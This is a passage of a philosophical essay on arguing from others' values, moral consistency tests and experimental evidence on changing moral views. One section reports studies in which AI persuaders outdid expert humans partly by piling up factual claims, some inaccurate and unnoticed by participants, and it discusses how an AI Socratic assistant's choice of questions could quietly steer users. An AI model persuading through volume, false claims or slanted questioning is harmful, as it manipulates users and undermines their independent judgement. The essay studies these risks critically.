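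Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". The arguer must explain his intentions openly and say that he does not assert the premises. His aim is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly his own. For example, a believer might regard other people's religious liberty as a limit God has set on his own liberty. An unbeliever can offer him this reason for toleration without asserting it.

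Showing that a doctrine permits toleration is easier than showing that it requires it. Showing that it permits toleration is enough for a believer who already sees toleration's appeal and holds back only because he thinks his faith forbids it, but a believer who sees no appeal in it needs a further reason.

The political philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens imagined a man called Ian, who wants the law to enforce his religion because he believes that God commands it. Suppose the law in question fines people who stay away from church, and a neighbour, Vera, wants to talk him out of it. She tells him that she does not believe in God and would oppose the law whatever God wanted, but that she thinks his own beliefs count against it:

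1. God wants people to worship him sincerely.
2. People who worship only because they fear a fine do not worship sincerely.
3. The people whom the law brings to church worship only because they fear a fine.
4. So the law does not bring God any of the worship he wants.

If Ian supported the law only for the sake of that worship, he has lost his reason for it. If he also believes that God does not want people to suffer for nothing, he has a reason to oppose it.

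Ian may reply that people who come out of fear will hear the sermon and end up believing it. (The clergyman Jonas Proast made a similar reply to Locke, who had argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* that force cannot produce belief.) He may say that the law is there to protect children from a bad example, so their parents' sincerity is irrelevant. Or he may tell Vera that she has misunderstood his religion, because God commands people to attend whether they mean it or not. Vera can dispute what sermons do to reluctant listeners as well as anyone can, but she has to listen to Ian about what he believes God commands.

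*The limits of conjecture* (Badano and Nuti, 2019) summarises a much larger conjecture about Islam by Andrew March, who is not a Muslim. On some interpretations of the Qur'an, Muslims must emigrate from any non-Muslim country and cannot recognise the authority of a non-Muslim state. March countered these interpretations with the idea of *aman*, a contractual obligation to be loyal to a state that gives one protection. He concluded that the most plausible interpretation of the tradition is consistent with a society in which Muslims and non-Muslims cooperate as equals. Someone who doubts that accepting a state's protection creates any obligation could still honestly use March's argument with a person who believes it does.

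### The outsider's motives

*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman 2012) defends arguing from values one does not share against three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a doctrine they don't hold.

Clayton and Stevens raised a version of the first worry, that a liberal who argues from scripture already knows which conclusion he wants and so will tend to find an interpretation that supports it. In *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, Wong (2018) replied that everyone enters a discussion with a view, and that this is dishonest only if the view is concealed. He asked the arguer to disclose his own beliefs and intentions and to be open to changing his mind, even if that means giving up liberalism.

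In their answer to Wong, Clayton and Stevens agreed that a speaker who meets these conditions is sincere, but pointed out that he may not seem so. Disclosure can even make matters worse. If Vera tells Ian that there are excellent reasons to think his religion false, but that if she believed it she would oppose the law, he may conclude that she is humouring him. He may also find it arrogant of her to explain his faith to him.

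These are reasons to doubt that Vera will succeed, but they don't show that she is dishonest. I also think Wong asks too much. Vera should be ready to learn that she has misread Ian's religion, since she is making claims about it. But if she tells him frankly that nothing he could say would make her accept fining people for missing church, she has not deceived him. He may think it unfair that only his views are open to revision, and he can end the conversation.

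Bias does more harm when the listener knows less than the speaker. A priest will notice if Vera quotes only the verses that help her, but a teenager who converted last month may not, so she can mislead him even though every verse is genuine. It is also manipulative to use an argument one knows is bad by the listener's own standards, such as one that depends on a mistranslation.

Even an honest conjecture can do harm. By arguing about what God wants, Vera encourages Ian to keep deciding questions of law by asking what God wants. She may welcome his answer about church attendance but be appalled by his answer about divorce the next year.

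### Power and knowledge

The charge of cultural imperialism is most serious when the arguer has power over the listener. Badano and Nuti discuss conjecture as a way to stop Muslim citizens from being drawn into extremism. Under Prevent, a British government strategy, teachers and other public employees have a duty to report people who seem at risk of this. A teacher who tries March's argument on a pupil may therefore have to report him if his answer suggests he is at risk. Even if she is open about her own beliefs, the chance of being reported gives him a strong reason to agree with her, whatever he thinks the Qur'an says.

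An outsider who lacks the authority to interpret a faith can study it. Clayton and Stevens report that Schwartzman suggests he set out his scholarly credentials, which March could do and most politicians could not. Some believers will say that nobody can understand their faith without living it, or without reading its scripture in the original language. In Clayton and Stevens's account, Schwartzman replies that this standard is unreasonably high, and that a view nobody can explain to outsiders is hardly a suitable basis for political power over them. This is a good argument against letting such a view determine the law. But it doesn't help the outsider understand the faith any better, so the believer can still reject his interpretation.

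The outsider also has to know whom the listener trusts. Some believers accept a teaching because of who taught it, and an ingenious argument from scripture won't move them if their church has already ruled on the question. Wong gives the example of Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, who spoke to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical institution, in 2015. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos to support his view that extreme inequality is a great moral wrong, and admitted that he was no theologian. He was as candid as Wong would want, but he also cited Pope Francis, whom evangelicals do not regard as an authority. A conservative could also accept both verses and say that they call for private charity, not redistribution. Wong's evidence that the speech did some good is press reports in which a few students said they liked it.

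Clayton and Stevens would rather leave the task to insiders, such as the Muslim scholar Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, who argues from within Islam for an interpretation of its law that is compatible with constitutional democracy. An insider asserts his premises, so nobody can accuse him of pretending to hold them. He may still meet hostility, since members of the same church often denounce each other as heretics. Clayton and Stevens accept that whether insiders or outsiders persuade better is an empirical question, and they cite no experiment that would settle it. In any case, Vera is Ian's neighbour, and she can't rely on a theologian being there whenever they talk.

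### What Vera owes Ian

Rawls's requirement of openness is easy to justify. If Ian knows that Vera is an unbeliever campaigning against the law, he can take that into account when he judges her choice of verses.

Vera should also let Ian correct the premises. Badano and Nuti observe that people do not generally hold anything close to a fully worked-out, consistent doctrine. A speaker who has read the theologians may therefore build an excellent argument from beliefs that none of the listeners hold. If Ian says he has never cared whether worship is sincere, Vera can ask him why his church preaches against hypocrites, but she can't insist that he believes her first premise.

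An ad hominem argument shows that a person must give up some belief, but not which one, so honesty also requires Vera not to hide from Ian that he could keep supporting the law and give up a different belief. She need not list every alternative, but she must not tell him that he has no choice. If he asks whether he could stop believing that God cares about sincerity, she should say yes.

Suppose a man believes that God made all people equal and also that his town should treat refugees as inferiors. A friend may be uncomfortable pointing out that he could resolve the conflict by giving up his belief in equality, because he might do so, as Calhoun did over slavery. She may have a good moral reason not to mention that option, just as people sometimes have a good reason to lie. But if he changes his mind about refugees only because he never noticed the alternative, she hasn't learned whether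 his prejudice could survive the argument.

### A machine that asks the questions

A machine has no church or party, so it might seem well placed to question people about their values without promoting any others. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed using AI to help people become more moral. They argued that this would be better than using biotechnology, which they considered dangerous and very controversial. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argued that AI could do this more effectively than human teachers only if it increased people's capacity to decide for themselves by reflection and did not try to influence their behaviour directly.

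Suppose a man tells such an assistant that children ought to look after their parents, and that he is moving his mother into a care home because she is lonely. The assistant could apply the five tests without having to tell him what children owe their parents. It could look up whether people in care homes are less lonely. It could ask whether a home is the only remedy for loneliness, since otherwise his conclusion doesn't follow. It could remind him that he condemned his brother-in-law last year for the same decision, and ask whether his principle also applies to a woman whose father beat her.

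But the assistant would have to choose which questions to ask. Someone with 50 moral beliefs has 1,225 pairs of beliefs and 230,300 sets of four, and it took four beliefs to produce the inconsistency about buying meat. Most of these sets will be consistent, but working through the rest could still take years. Suppose the assistant often asks meat-eaters about cruelty to cats but never asks vegetarians about the mice that die when farmers harvest wheat. More people will give up meat than otherwise would, even though the assistant has never argued against eating it.

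Even when an assistant points out only one inconsistency, its wording can favour one side. Asking "You think it is wrong to cause great suffering for a minor pleasure, so can you justify buying this meat?" invites a different answer from asking "You think it is fine to buy this meat, so is your principle about suffering too strict?"

A designer could make the assistant choose conflicts at random, but then it would spend most of its time on trivial ones. If it concentrates on important ones, someone has to decide what is important, and a utilitarian and a Catholic would decide differently. Letting the user choose the topic avoids that problem, but people may avoid the beliefs they least want to examine. The best policy is probably to publish the assistant's rules for selecting questions, present each conflict from both directions, and let users ask for objections to their opponents' views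 as well as to their own. That would reduce the bias and make it easier to see, but it would not remove it.

Human teachers have the same problem, and Socrates chose his questions with a conclusion in mind. But a teacher with a blind spot affects a few hundred pupils, whereas hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Companies could also gain influence, less obviously, by deciding which inconsistencies their models point out.

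### Persuading people and giving them reasons

Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI systems that were trying to persuade people, which a Socratic assistant is not supposed to do. They cite earlier research in which chatbots changed people's moral stance, but their own experiments were about British policy issues and charitable giving. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

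In the experiments on policy, each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which issues to argue and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI was still more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

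| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, partly by showing them what the AI would have said in their place, and the AI led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers also made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared. The average conversation then had about 12 checkable factual claims, down from about 37.

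Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of *accurate* claims for only 75 per cent. These are group averages, so they do not show that one more claim will sway a particular person. A limit on length and speed also changes more than the number of claims. But participants do not seem to have noticed when claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

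So we can infer little about the quality of an argument from its success in persuading people. Someone who comes to support a policy because of a false claim about its effects holds a derived judgement that rests on a false belief, which the test of false fact is meant to expose. A listener would also find it hard to correct the premises, as Ian could correct Vera's, or to refuse each step, as Polus could, when a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes contains 37 claims.

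The AI didn't necessarily just overwhelm people. If it had, one might expect its effect to fade proportionally faster than the human persuaders' effect, and it did not. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

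The experiment closest to ordinary moral argument was about charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, so it gave facts to people who presumably already thought that saving children was good. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect of either conversation. If the AI had converted people to Singer's principle about the drowning child, they would probably still have been giving.

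## Do these tests change what people think?

Whether an argument gives a person a reason to change is a different question from whether the person responds to it, and only the second calls for experiments. The man with four inconsistent beliefs about meat might follow the argument and go on eating meat as before, though he would still have a reason to change something. Someone else might change her mind about a policy because a chatbot told her something untrue, even though that gave her no good reason to.

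Haidt, who studied moral dumbfounding, claimed in 2001 that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction", which people produce after they have reached a judgement (quoted in Stanley et al., 2019). If he is right, the five tests may supply good reasons that hardly anyone acts on. But he said only "usually", and several groups of researchers have looked for exceptions.

### Blaming a whole group

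Many people who blame Muslims in general for a terrorist attack would not blame white people in general for a massacre by a white supremacist. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, tested whether pointing this out would reduce the blame. They recruited non-Muslim Americans through a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible Muslims were for recent attacks in Paris or Brussels.

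The researchers first compared eight short videos. In one, a Muslim American woman told an interviewer that people blame all Muslims for terrorism but do not blame all Christians for what Christian extremists do. This was the only video that significantly reduced blame compared with watching nothing, although people asked to predict the result had expected it to have no effect. One video in eight might succeed by luck, so the researchers tested it again on new participants and got almost the same result.

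They then replaced the video with questions. Participants rated how responsible they were, and how responsible white Americans were, for murders by three white men. One was Dylann Roof, who killed nine black parishioners during a prayer service in 2015 and cited his white identity as a motive. Participants next rated individual Muslims, such as a bank teller in Jordan called Ahmad, and finally Muslims in general. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they also asked how responsible mainstream Christians were for the Ku Klux Klan.

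| Experiment | Participants, all groups | Average blame, control group | Average blame, hypocrisy group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1,765 | 29.8 | 20.7 | 0.29 |
| Video, repeated | 582 | 29.9 | 20.5 | 0.31 |
| Questions | 593 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 0.47 |
| Questions, repeated | 585 | 34.1 | 11.7 | 0.78 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the first experiment with questions, participants who had answered them were also less willing to sign anti-Muslim petitions (*d* = 0.26) and less supportive of anti-Muslim policies (*d* = 0.23), though their general feelings about Muslims were not significantly warmer.

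The same experiment included a version of the test of false fact. Another group guessed what share of recent terrorist attacks in Europe Muslims had committed. Their average guess was 39 per cent. The researchers then told them the true figure was under 2 per cent, but they still blamed Muslims about as much as the control group did.

Correcting facts may still be useful, because the participants' blame may not have depended on the false belief. Someone can think that ordinary Muslims should have stopped the attackers without believing that Muslims commit most attacks. Bruneau and colleagues warned against treating the failures as evidence against the general approach. They suggested that people might respond better if they discovered the figures for themselves, without first giving a wrong answer.

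### Did the participants respond to the inconsistency?

Bruneau and colleagues called their questions Socratic, but Socrates questioned Polus only after Polus had stated a thesis. The American participants made their admissions first and gave their verdict on Muslims last, so they could avoid contradicting themselves. The researchers suspected that people who had to say at the start how much they blamed Muslims might feel trapped and become defensive. They cited studies in which people who supported environmental policies recalled times when they had wasted water. In one study people then used less water, but in another they decided that water rationing was less important.

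In an ordinary argument, people have usually said what they think before anyone questions them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that one can keep people from expressing an inconsistent view than that one can talk them out of a view they have already expressed.

Habit could also explain the results, since someone who has just moved a slider close to zero several times may do so again. The petitions count against this, because people don't sign a petition with a slider, but the effect on signing was small.

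A follow-up in Spain provides better evidence. Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) preregistered the study reported in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Cosmos' *Highlighting hypocrisy reduces anti-Muslim sentiment* reports more than 600 participants. The exercise reduced collective blame and hostility to Muslims relative to a matched control group, and the effects were still present a month and a year later. A second study replicated the benefits. Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *1 Minute Intervention to Reduce Prejudice Through Logic* quotes a description of the result as a "fourfold difference from the control group", though a ratio can look large when both scores are low.

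The effect lasted a year, which would be unlikely if people had only picked up a habit in how they moved the slider. The exercise also worked best on people with a strong preference for consistency, as one would expect if they were responding to an inconsistency. It is surprising that an exercise of about a minute had such a lasting effect, especially since the chatbots' effect on people's policy views mostly faded sooner. Bruneau and Kteily worked on both the American and the Spanish studies, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the exercise would be stronger evidence than another by the same team.

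### One patient, five organs

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) examined the test of unacceptable consequences more directly in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, using the case of the doctor with five dying patients and a healthy one. Nearly everyone says that he must spare the healthy one, but most people also agree that in life-or-death situations one should always use "whatever means necessary" to save the most lives.

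In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged a series of short stories one morning and then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle. Only some of them read the story about the organs, which came last. That evening 67 people came back and rated the principle again, without rereading the story. Those who had read about the organs agreed with the principle less than the others did, both immediately (*d* = 0.79) and about six hours later (*d* = 0.59).

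A second experiment, in which 117 people completed both parts, had the same result. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had not read about the organs would rate the principle higher about 82 per cent of the time immediately afterwards and 80 per cent of the time in the evening. Chance would give 50 per cent. Horne and colleagues also asked some participants about the principle only in the evening. These people had no morning answer to repeat, but the difference was still there, at 67 per cent. An earlier study with Spino (2013) found a similar immediate effect using the footbridge case.

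About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the second part. Their morning ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did, which is some reassurance that dropout did not skew the results. Six hours is a short delay, but it makes it less likely that the story only upset people for a few minutes.

It is harder to say what the participants changed their minds about. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing anybody. A woman who took the phrase to mean "spare no expense" may have noticed, after reading about the organs, that it covers murder. She would then rate the sentence lower without giving up any principle she held. This would still be useful, because people often need a case to see what they are agreeing to, but it is a smaller change than abandoning a principle.

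The rating also doesn't show what a participant now believes. A participant who moved the slider down may have replaced the principle with a better one, as the nurse in the casualty department did, or may just have become less sure.

### Which belief gives way?

In these experiments people gave up some of their support for the principle and kept their verdict on the doctor, though they could have done the reverse. Lerner et al. (2013) call conflicts of this kind "familiar epistemic dilemmas", and distinguish generalists, who think we should normally side with the principle, from particularists, who normally side with the case. Horne's results don't show that the participants were particularists, because everyone who saw the case judged it before rating the principle.

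A researcher could test this by asking half the participants about the principle first and the other half about the doctor first. Suppose the first group endorses the principle and then says, to be consistent, that the doctor may operate. The second group condemns the doctor and then rejects the principle for the same reason. Both groups would be consistent, but they would hold opposite views only because of the order of the questions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, among others, have discussed such order effects.

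Order effects matter because the order in which someone considers two beliefs is no evidence of which is true. If a student rejects utilitarianism only because her lecturer began with McCloskey's sheriff rather than with the theory, she can't claim that the sheriff case refuted it. She learned that she can't keep both beliefs, then gave up whichever was easier to change at the time. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, since its result may depend on where people start.

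Participants in the exercise about collective blame can become consistent either by blaming Muslims less or by deciding that white Americans share the guilt for Dylann Roof's murders. The first change is much easier, because by the time they reach the question about Muslims they have already denied that white Americans share the guilt. Reynolds quotes Bruneau as calling it "a very easy way to resolve" the inconsistency once people are aware of it. Most readers will think it is also the right change, because nobody is to blame for a massacre they had no part in, but that is a further moral judgement that does not follow from consistency alone.

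People can also be moved in the other direction. In the American studies, some participants watched an interview with a woman who attacked Islam as violent and primitive. The interview raised their collective blame by about ten points, roughly as much as the hypocrisy video lowered it.

Horne and colleagues suggest that coherence may matter particularly in ethics, where people have little hope of checking their beliefs independently, and they cite Campbell and Kumar (2012) in support. We can check whether it is raining by looking out of the window, but we can't check whether the doctor may operate in a similar way, so we compare that belief with our other beliefs. The experiments moderately support the idea that people do this. Horne's participants changed their ratings although nobody had pointed out a conflict, and the Spanish participants who most valued consistency responded most. The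 evidence on whether people are aware of making these comparisons is weaker, since Horne and colleagues inferred awareness from the ratings. Neither set of experiments could show that the changes made people's moral views more accurate.

### Fifty minutes on factory farming

Eating less meat takes more effort than moving a slider. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other read an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group then spent a 50-minute class discussing its article.

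Singer and Cokelet predicted that the students who studied meat ethics would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, whose earlier research had found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable difference. They tested these predictions on 13,642 receipts from 495 students who used their student cards at campus restaurants. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a repeat of the research with 730 students, all of whom read Rachels.

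| | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed after the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 54% |
| Agreed in the comparison | 29% (charity group) | 37% (same students before the class) |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before and after | 52%, then 45% | 51%, then 42% |
| The same purchases by the comparison group | 52% both times | no change |

So Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, at least for purchases with student cards. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and in both groups 10 per cent of those who used it chose a vegetarian or vegan item. But only 373 students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a difference of about six percentage points.

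The second study is weaker evidence about purchases than the first. Only 113 of the students had used their cards, which gave the researchers about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2020. They compared these students with 226 others who had similar ID numbers but had not taken the classes. Students who choose philosophy may differ from other students. Still, the fall was at least as large as in the first study, and the researchers had published their main predictions in advance.

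It isn't clear how long such changes last. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat purchases in the 2020 study showed no sign of rising again within two months. The researchers had hoped to follow the later group for a year, but the pandemic prevented this. They describe a similar study by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which 215 economics students at Occidental College either heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate or had a class on economic inequality. Among those who heard about meat, the share of meals containing it fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

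### What happened in the classroom?

Discovering an inconsistency may explain the change, since Rachels' argument is close to the one about the four beliefs, but other parts of the class may also have contributed. In 2020 the students could also watch a film with footage from factory farms, and all the teaching assistants who taught the classes on meat were vegetarians.

The 2023 study separated some of these influences. Only half the students saw the film in class, but opinions changed by about the same amount in both groups, although the film may have had some additional effect on what students bought. Students whose teachers said they themselves ate meat also came to disapprove more of eating it, so the teacher's example cannot explain the whole change.

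Other students may have had more influence. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the figure ranged from 5 per cent in one class to 79 per cent in another. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. Differences this large suggest that students were partly copying each other, unless the arguments were much better in some classes than in others.

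The charity group in the 2020 study discussed Singer's article, which argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a poor person's life. Afterwards, these students were no more likely than the meat group to think such spending wrong, and they expressed less intention to avoid it (*d* = 0.25). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggested that students may have reacted against the challenge to their spending. Or they may have learned how much Singer counts as a luxury, including $200 a month on restaurant meals, and realised what giving it up would involve.

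If the second explanation is right, the students behaved like the reader who reasons backwards from Singer's conclusion about the drowning child. A student can skip a burger at lunch and still eat well, but one who accepted Singer's conclusion would have to change most of what she does with her money. That difference fits the suggestion that people restore consistency in whatever way is easiest, but this is only a guess, because the two articles differ in many other ways.

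Opinion also changed more than conduct did. After the class in 2023, 54 per cent of those who answered both questionnaires agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, but only 34 per cent said they would avoid it or eat it at most once a week for the next month. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but say they eat it about as often. Like the councillor with the sofa, many of them may have consistent beliefs that they don't live by.

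### A semester of moral philosophy

A single class may be too short for an argument to have its full effect. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and compared them with 62 students not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, the students used a seven-point scale to judge a dozen practices, including abortion, the death penalty and testing medicines on animals. They also rated how much each judgement relied on deliberation and how much on intuition.

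The philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more per question on average. This difference is small, but they were also more likely to move from one side of an issue to the other. They said they had come to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition.

The students who deliberated more did not change their minds more, but they did tend to become more confident, as Haidt would predict if people reason mainly to support what they already think. Those whose views changed tended to be the ones who came to rely less on intuition. Oktar and colleagues concluded that arguments can change moral views by making people distrust their intuitions. For example, a student who feels sure that euthanasia is wrong may hear good arguments on both sides, begin to doubt the feeling, and only then reconsider.

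This would explain how both Haidt and his critics could be partly right, but it depends on people knowing what their judgements are based on. A student who has changed her mind about euthanasia may say her old view was just a feeling *because* she no longer holds it. In an experiment that could have helped settle this, half the philosophy students on the course spent part of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias people. This made little measurable difference, either because the exercise did not work or because there were too few students to detect its effect.

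The measure also did not record the direction of change. A student who came to think that the American government owes reparations for slavery would have counted the same as one who came to think that it does not.

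## Can an abhorrent view pass every test, and may one still reject it?

Many people in those experiments had something to correct, such as a readiness to blame Muslims in general but not Christians. It is harder to know how to answer someone whose moral view is abhorrent but contains no mistake that an opponent can point out. Hare considered such a person in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), along with an argument he expected to work on nearly everyone else.

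### A creditor in debt

Hare adapted his example from a parable in St Matthew's Gospel. In the abridged text that Gensler, Spurgin and Swindal include in *Ethics*, a man owes money to a second man, who owes money to a third, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. Call the three men Arthur, Brian and Carl. Brian wants to jail Arthur and asks himself whether he can say that he ought to. Hare's argument goes roughly like this:

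1. If Brian ought to jail Arthur for not paying, anyone in Brian's position ought to jail his own debtor.
2. Carl is in Brian's position, and his debtor is Brian.
3. So if Brian ought to jail Arthur, Carl ought to jail Brian.
4. Anyone who sincerely says that Carl ought to jail Brian is prescribing that Carl do it.
5. Brian won't prescribe that, because he doesn't want to go to prison.
6. So Brian can't sincerely say that he ought to jail Arthur.

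Step 1 relies on universalisability, the requirement to judge two cases the same way if their relevant features are the same, no matter who is involved. Step 4 relies on Hare's view that moral judgements are prescriptions, which entail commands.

Hare thought the argument needed facts, logic, inclinations and imagination. If Brian doesn't know what prison does to a debtor, he won't understand what he is prescribing. If he doesn't care what happens to himself or anyone else, he has no reason to reject the prescription. If he lacks imagination, the thought of being in Arthur's place may not affect him. But imagination can make things worse if he is unwilling to universalise, because a vindictive man who vividly pictures Arthur's misery may enjoy it more.

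The argument doesn't require Carl to exist. Even if Brian had no debts, Hare would ask him what he prescribes for an imaginary case in which he is the debtor. So the argument doesn't depend on Brian's fear that Carl will copy him. Hare claims that, given Brian's dislike of prison, Brian can't consistently assent to a universal principle. He doesn't derive an "ought" from that dislike.

Hare said that the argument enables us to reject a moral judgement, not to arrive at one, so Brian has not learned that he ought to leave Arthur alone. Brian could also make the weaker claim that he *may* jail Arthur. He must then agree that Carl may jail him, but he can still hope Carl won't, just as a chess player accepts that her opponent may take her queen.

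### Ways out

Brian can escape the argument by not making moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes that if he simply decides to put Arthur in prison, there may be nothing to say to him. But he then can't claim to be in the right, as many people in his position would want to.

He might instead say that the cases differ because Arthur is black and he is white. Hare would ask him to imagine that their colours were reversed. Hare also invented a story in which Soviet agents spread a germ that permanently turns white skin black and black skin white. A white man who thinks that colour alone justifies oppression must say that if he catches the disease, the people he used to oppress will have the right to oppress him.

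One could try to rule out such views by definition, for instance by saying that a difference in skin colour can't be a "moral" reason for treating people differently. Hare objected that a list of the differences people treat as relevant might be different in South Africa or ancient Sparta. Hare (1963) also accused naturalists of trying to make "verbal legislation do the work of moral thought". A racist who learns that his view doesn't count as moral can call it something else and keep acting on it.

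The last way to escape the argument is to accept the prescription. Hare called someone a fanatic if he holds to an ideal even when it would be applied against himself. His example was a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews and is willing to go to the gas chamber if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare said logic does not prevent anyone from wanting this, but hardly anybody would choose it "with his eyes open".

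### How many Nazis were fanatics?

Nobody has counted how many Nazis of the 1930s hated Jews because of false beliefs, and we can't question them now. But their propaganda relied heavily on claims about fact. It told Germans that Jews were biologically inferior, had betrayed the army in 1918, and were plotting to rule the world. Its evidence for the plot included the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which *The Times* had exposed as a forgery in 1921. Someone who hated Jews because he believed these things held a derived judgement that rested on false beliefs. Hare asked why the Nazis made so much of German blood, and answered that they needed some difference between Germans and Jews to justify treating them differently, so they invented one.

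Many who did not believe the propaganda would probably have failed the test of consistency. In a speech to SS officers at Posen in 1943, Heinrich Himmler complained that every German had one decent Jew whom he wanted to spare. A man who thinks his neighbour Herr Levy should live because he is kind and honest has to explain why the same doesn't apply to kind and honest Jews in other towns. But Himmler wanted his listeners to become consistent by giving up such exceptions.

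The reversal of roles has occasionally happened in real life. Csanád Szegedi, a prominent member of the Hungarian far-right party Jobbik, discovered that his grandmother was a Jewish survivor of Auschwitz. He left the party in 2012 and became an observant Jew. His change of heart fits Hare's view that few antisemites are fanatics, but Hare hoped that imagining the reversal would be enough, and Szegedi changed only after an actual discovery. Daniel Burros, a Klan organiser and former member of the American Nazi Party, shot himself in 1965 after *The New York Times* reported that he was Jewish. He had known his ancestry all along and had made an exception for himself, which makes him less like a fanatic than his suicide suggests.

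Hare discussed a similar case in which a white man is horrified by the idea of marriage between black and white people. No discovery about the children of such marriages will change his mind, because his horror is not based on beliefs about them. If he thinks only a police state can prevent these marriages, he must be willing to live in one under the conditions he would impose on black people, with arbitrary arrests and the risk of being killed if he protests. Hare thought few would accept this, but that those few had many allies who believed in racial superiority or supposed that black people did not mind. He wanted philosophers to separate these beliefs from the rest and hand them to scientists to refute.

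Hare may have been too optimistic about how few would remain. Many people have died willingly for terrible causes. But a soldier who would gladly die as a hero may be unwilling to prescribe that he and his children be killed as vermin.

### A Nazi without mistakes

Suppose one man does remain. Ernst thinks there ought to be no Jews in the world, and he doesn't derive this from anything else. He knows that the *Protocols* are a forgery and that Jews are no more dangerous or dishonest than other people. He makes no exception for Herr Levy. If he found out that he was Jewish, he would want the authorities to kill him and his daughters, and he has thought carefully about what that would be like.

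An opponent can't correct Ernst's facts or his inferences, because both are sound. She can look for other premises he accepts and argue ad hominem from those. He may admire courage, love music and think parents should protect their children, all of which seem to count against murdering brave people, musicians and parents. But Ernst can say these things matter less than his ideal, and he will say the same about his own family. If she describes a dreadful consequence of his view, he accepts it.

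It is hard to believe that anyone like Ernst exists, because people who hate a group nearly always tell themselves that its members have done something to deserve it. But his view contains no contradiction, so nobody could refute it using only the five tests.

### Hare's second attempt

Hare tried to refute the fanatic with a tighter version of the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first set it out fully in 1972, and its logic became clear in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He now treated an ideal as one preference among others. To say sincerely what ought to happen, a person must consider every position he might occupy and give the preferences he would have in each as much weight as if he had them now. Ernst's ideal then counts only as much as he and others want it, and the victims' desire to live is likely to outweigh it. If Ernst still puts the ideal first, Hare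 would accuse him of a kind of egoism.

The new version also deals with a problem with the old one. A burglar can tell a judge, "You wouldn't want to go to prison if you were in my place", and the judge has to agree. She should think about the burglar's future victims too, but then she needs some way to balance his preferences against theirs. Hare's answer, a form of utilitarianism, was to satisfy preferences as fully as possible, counting everyone's equally.

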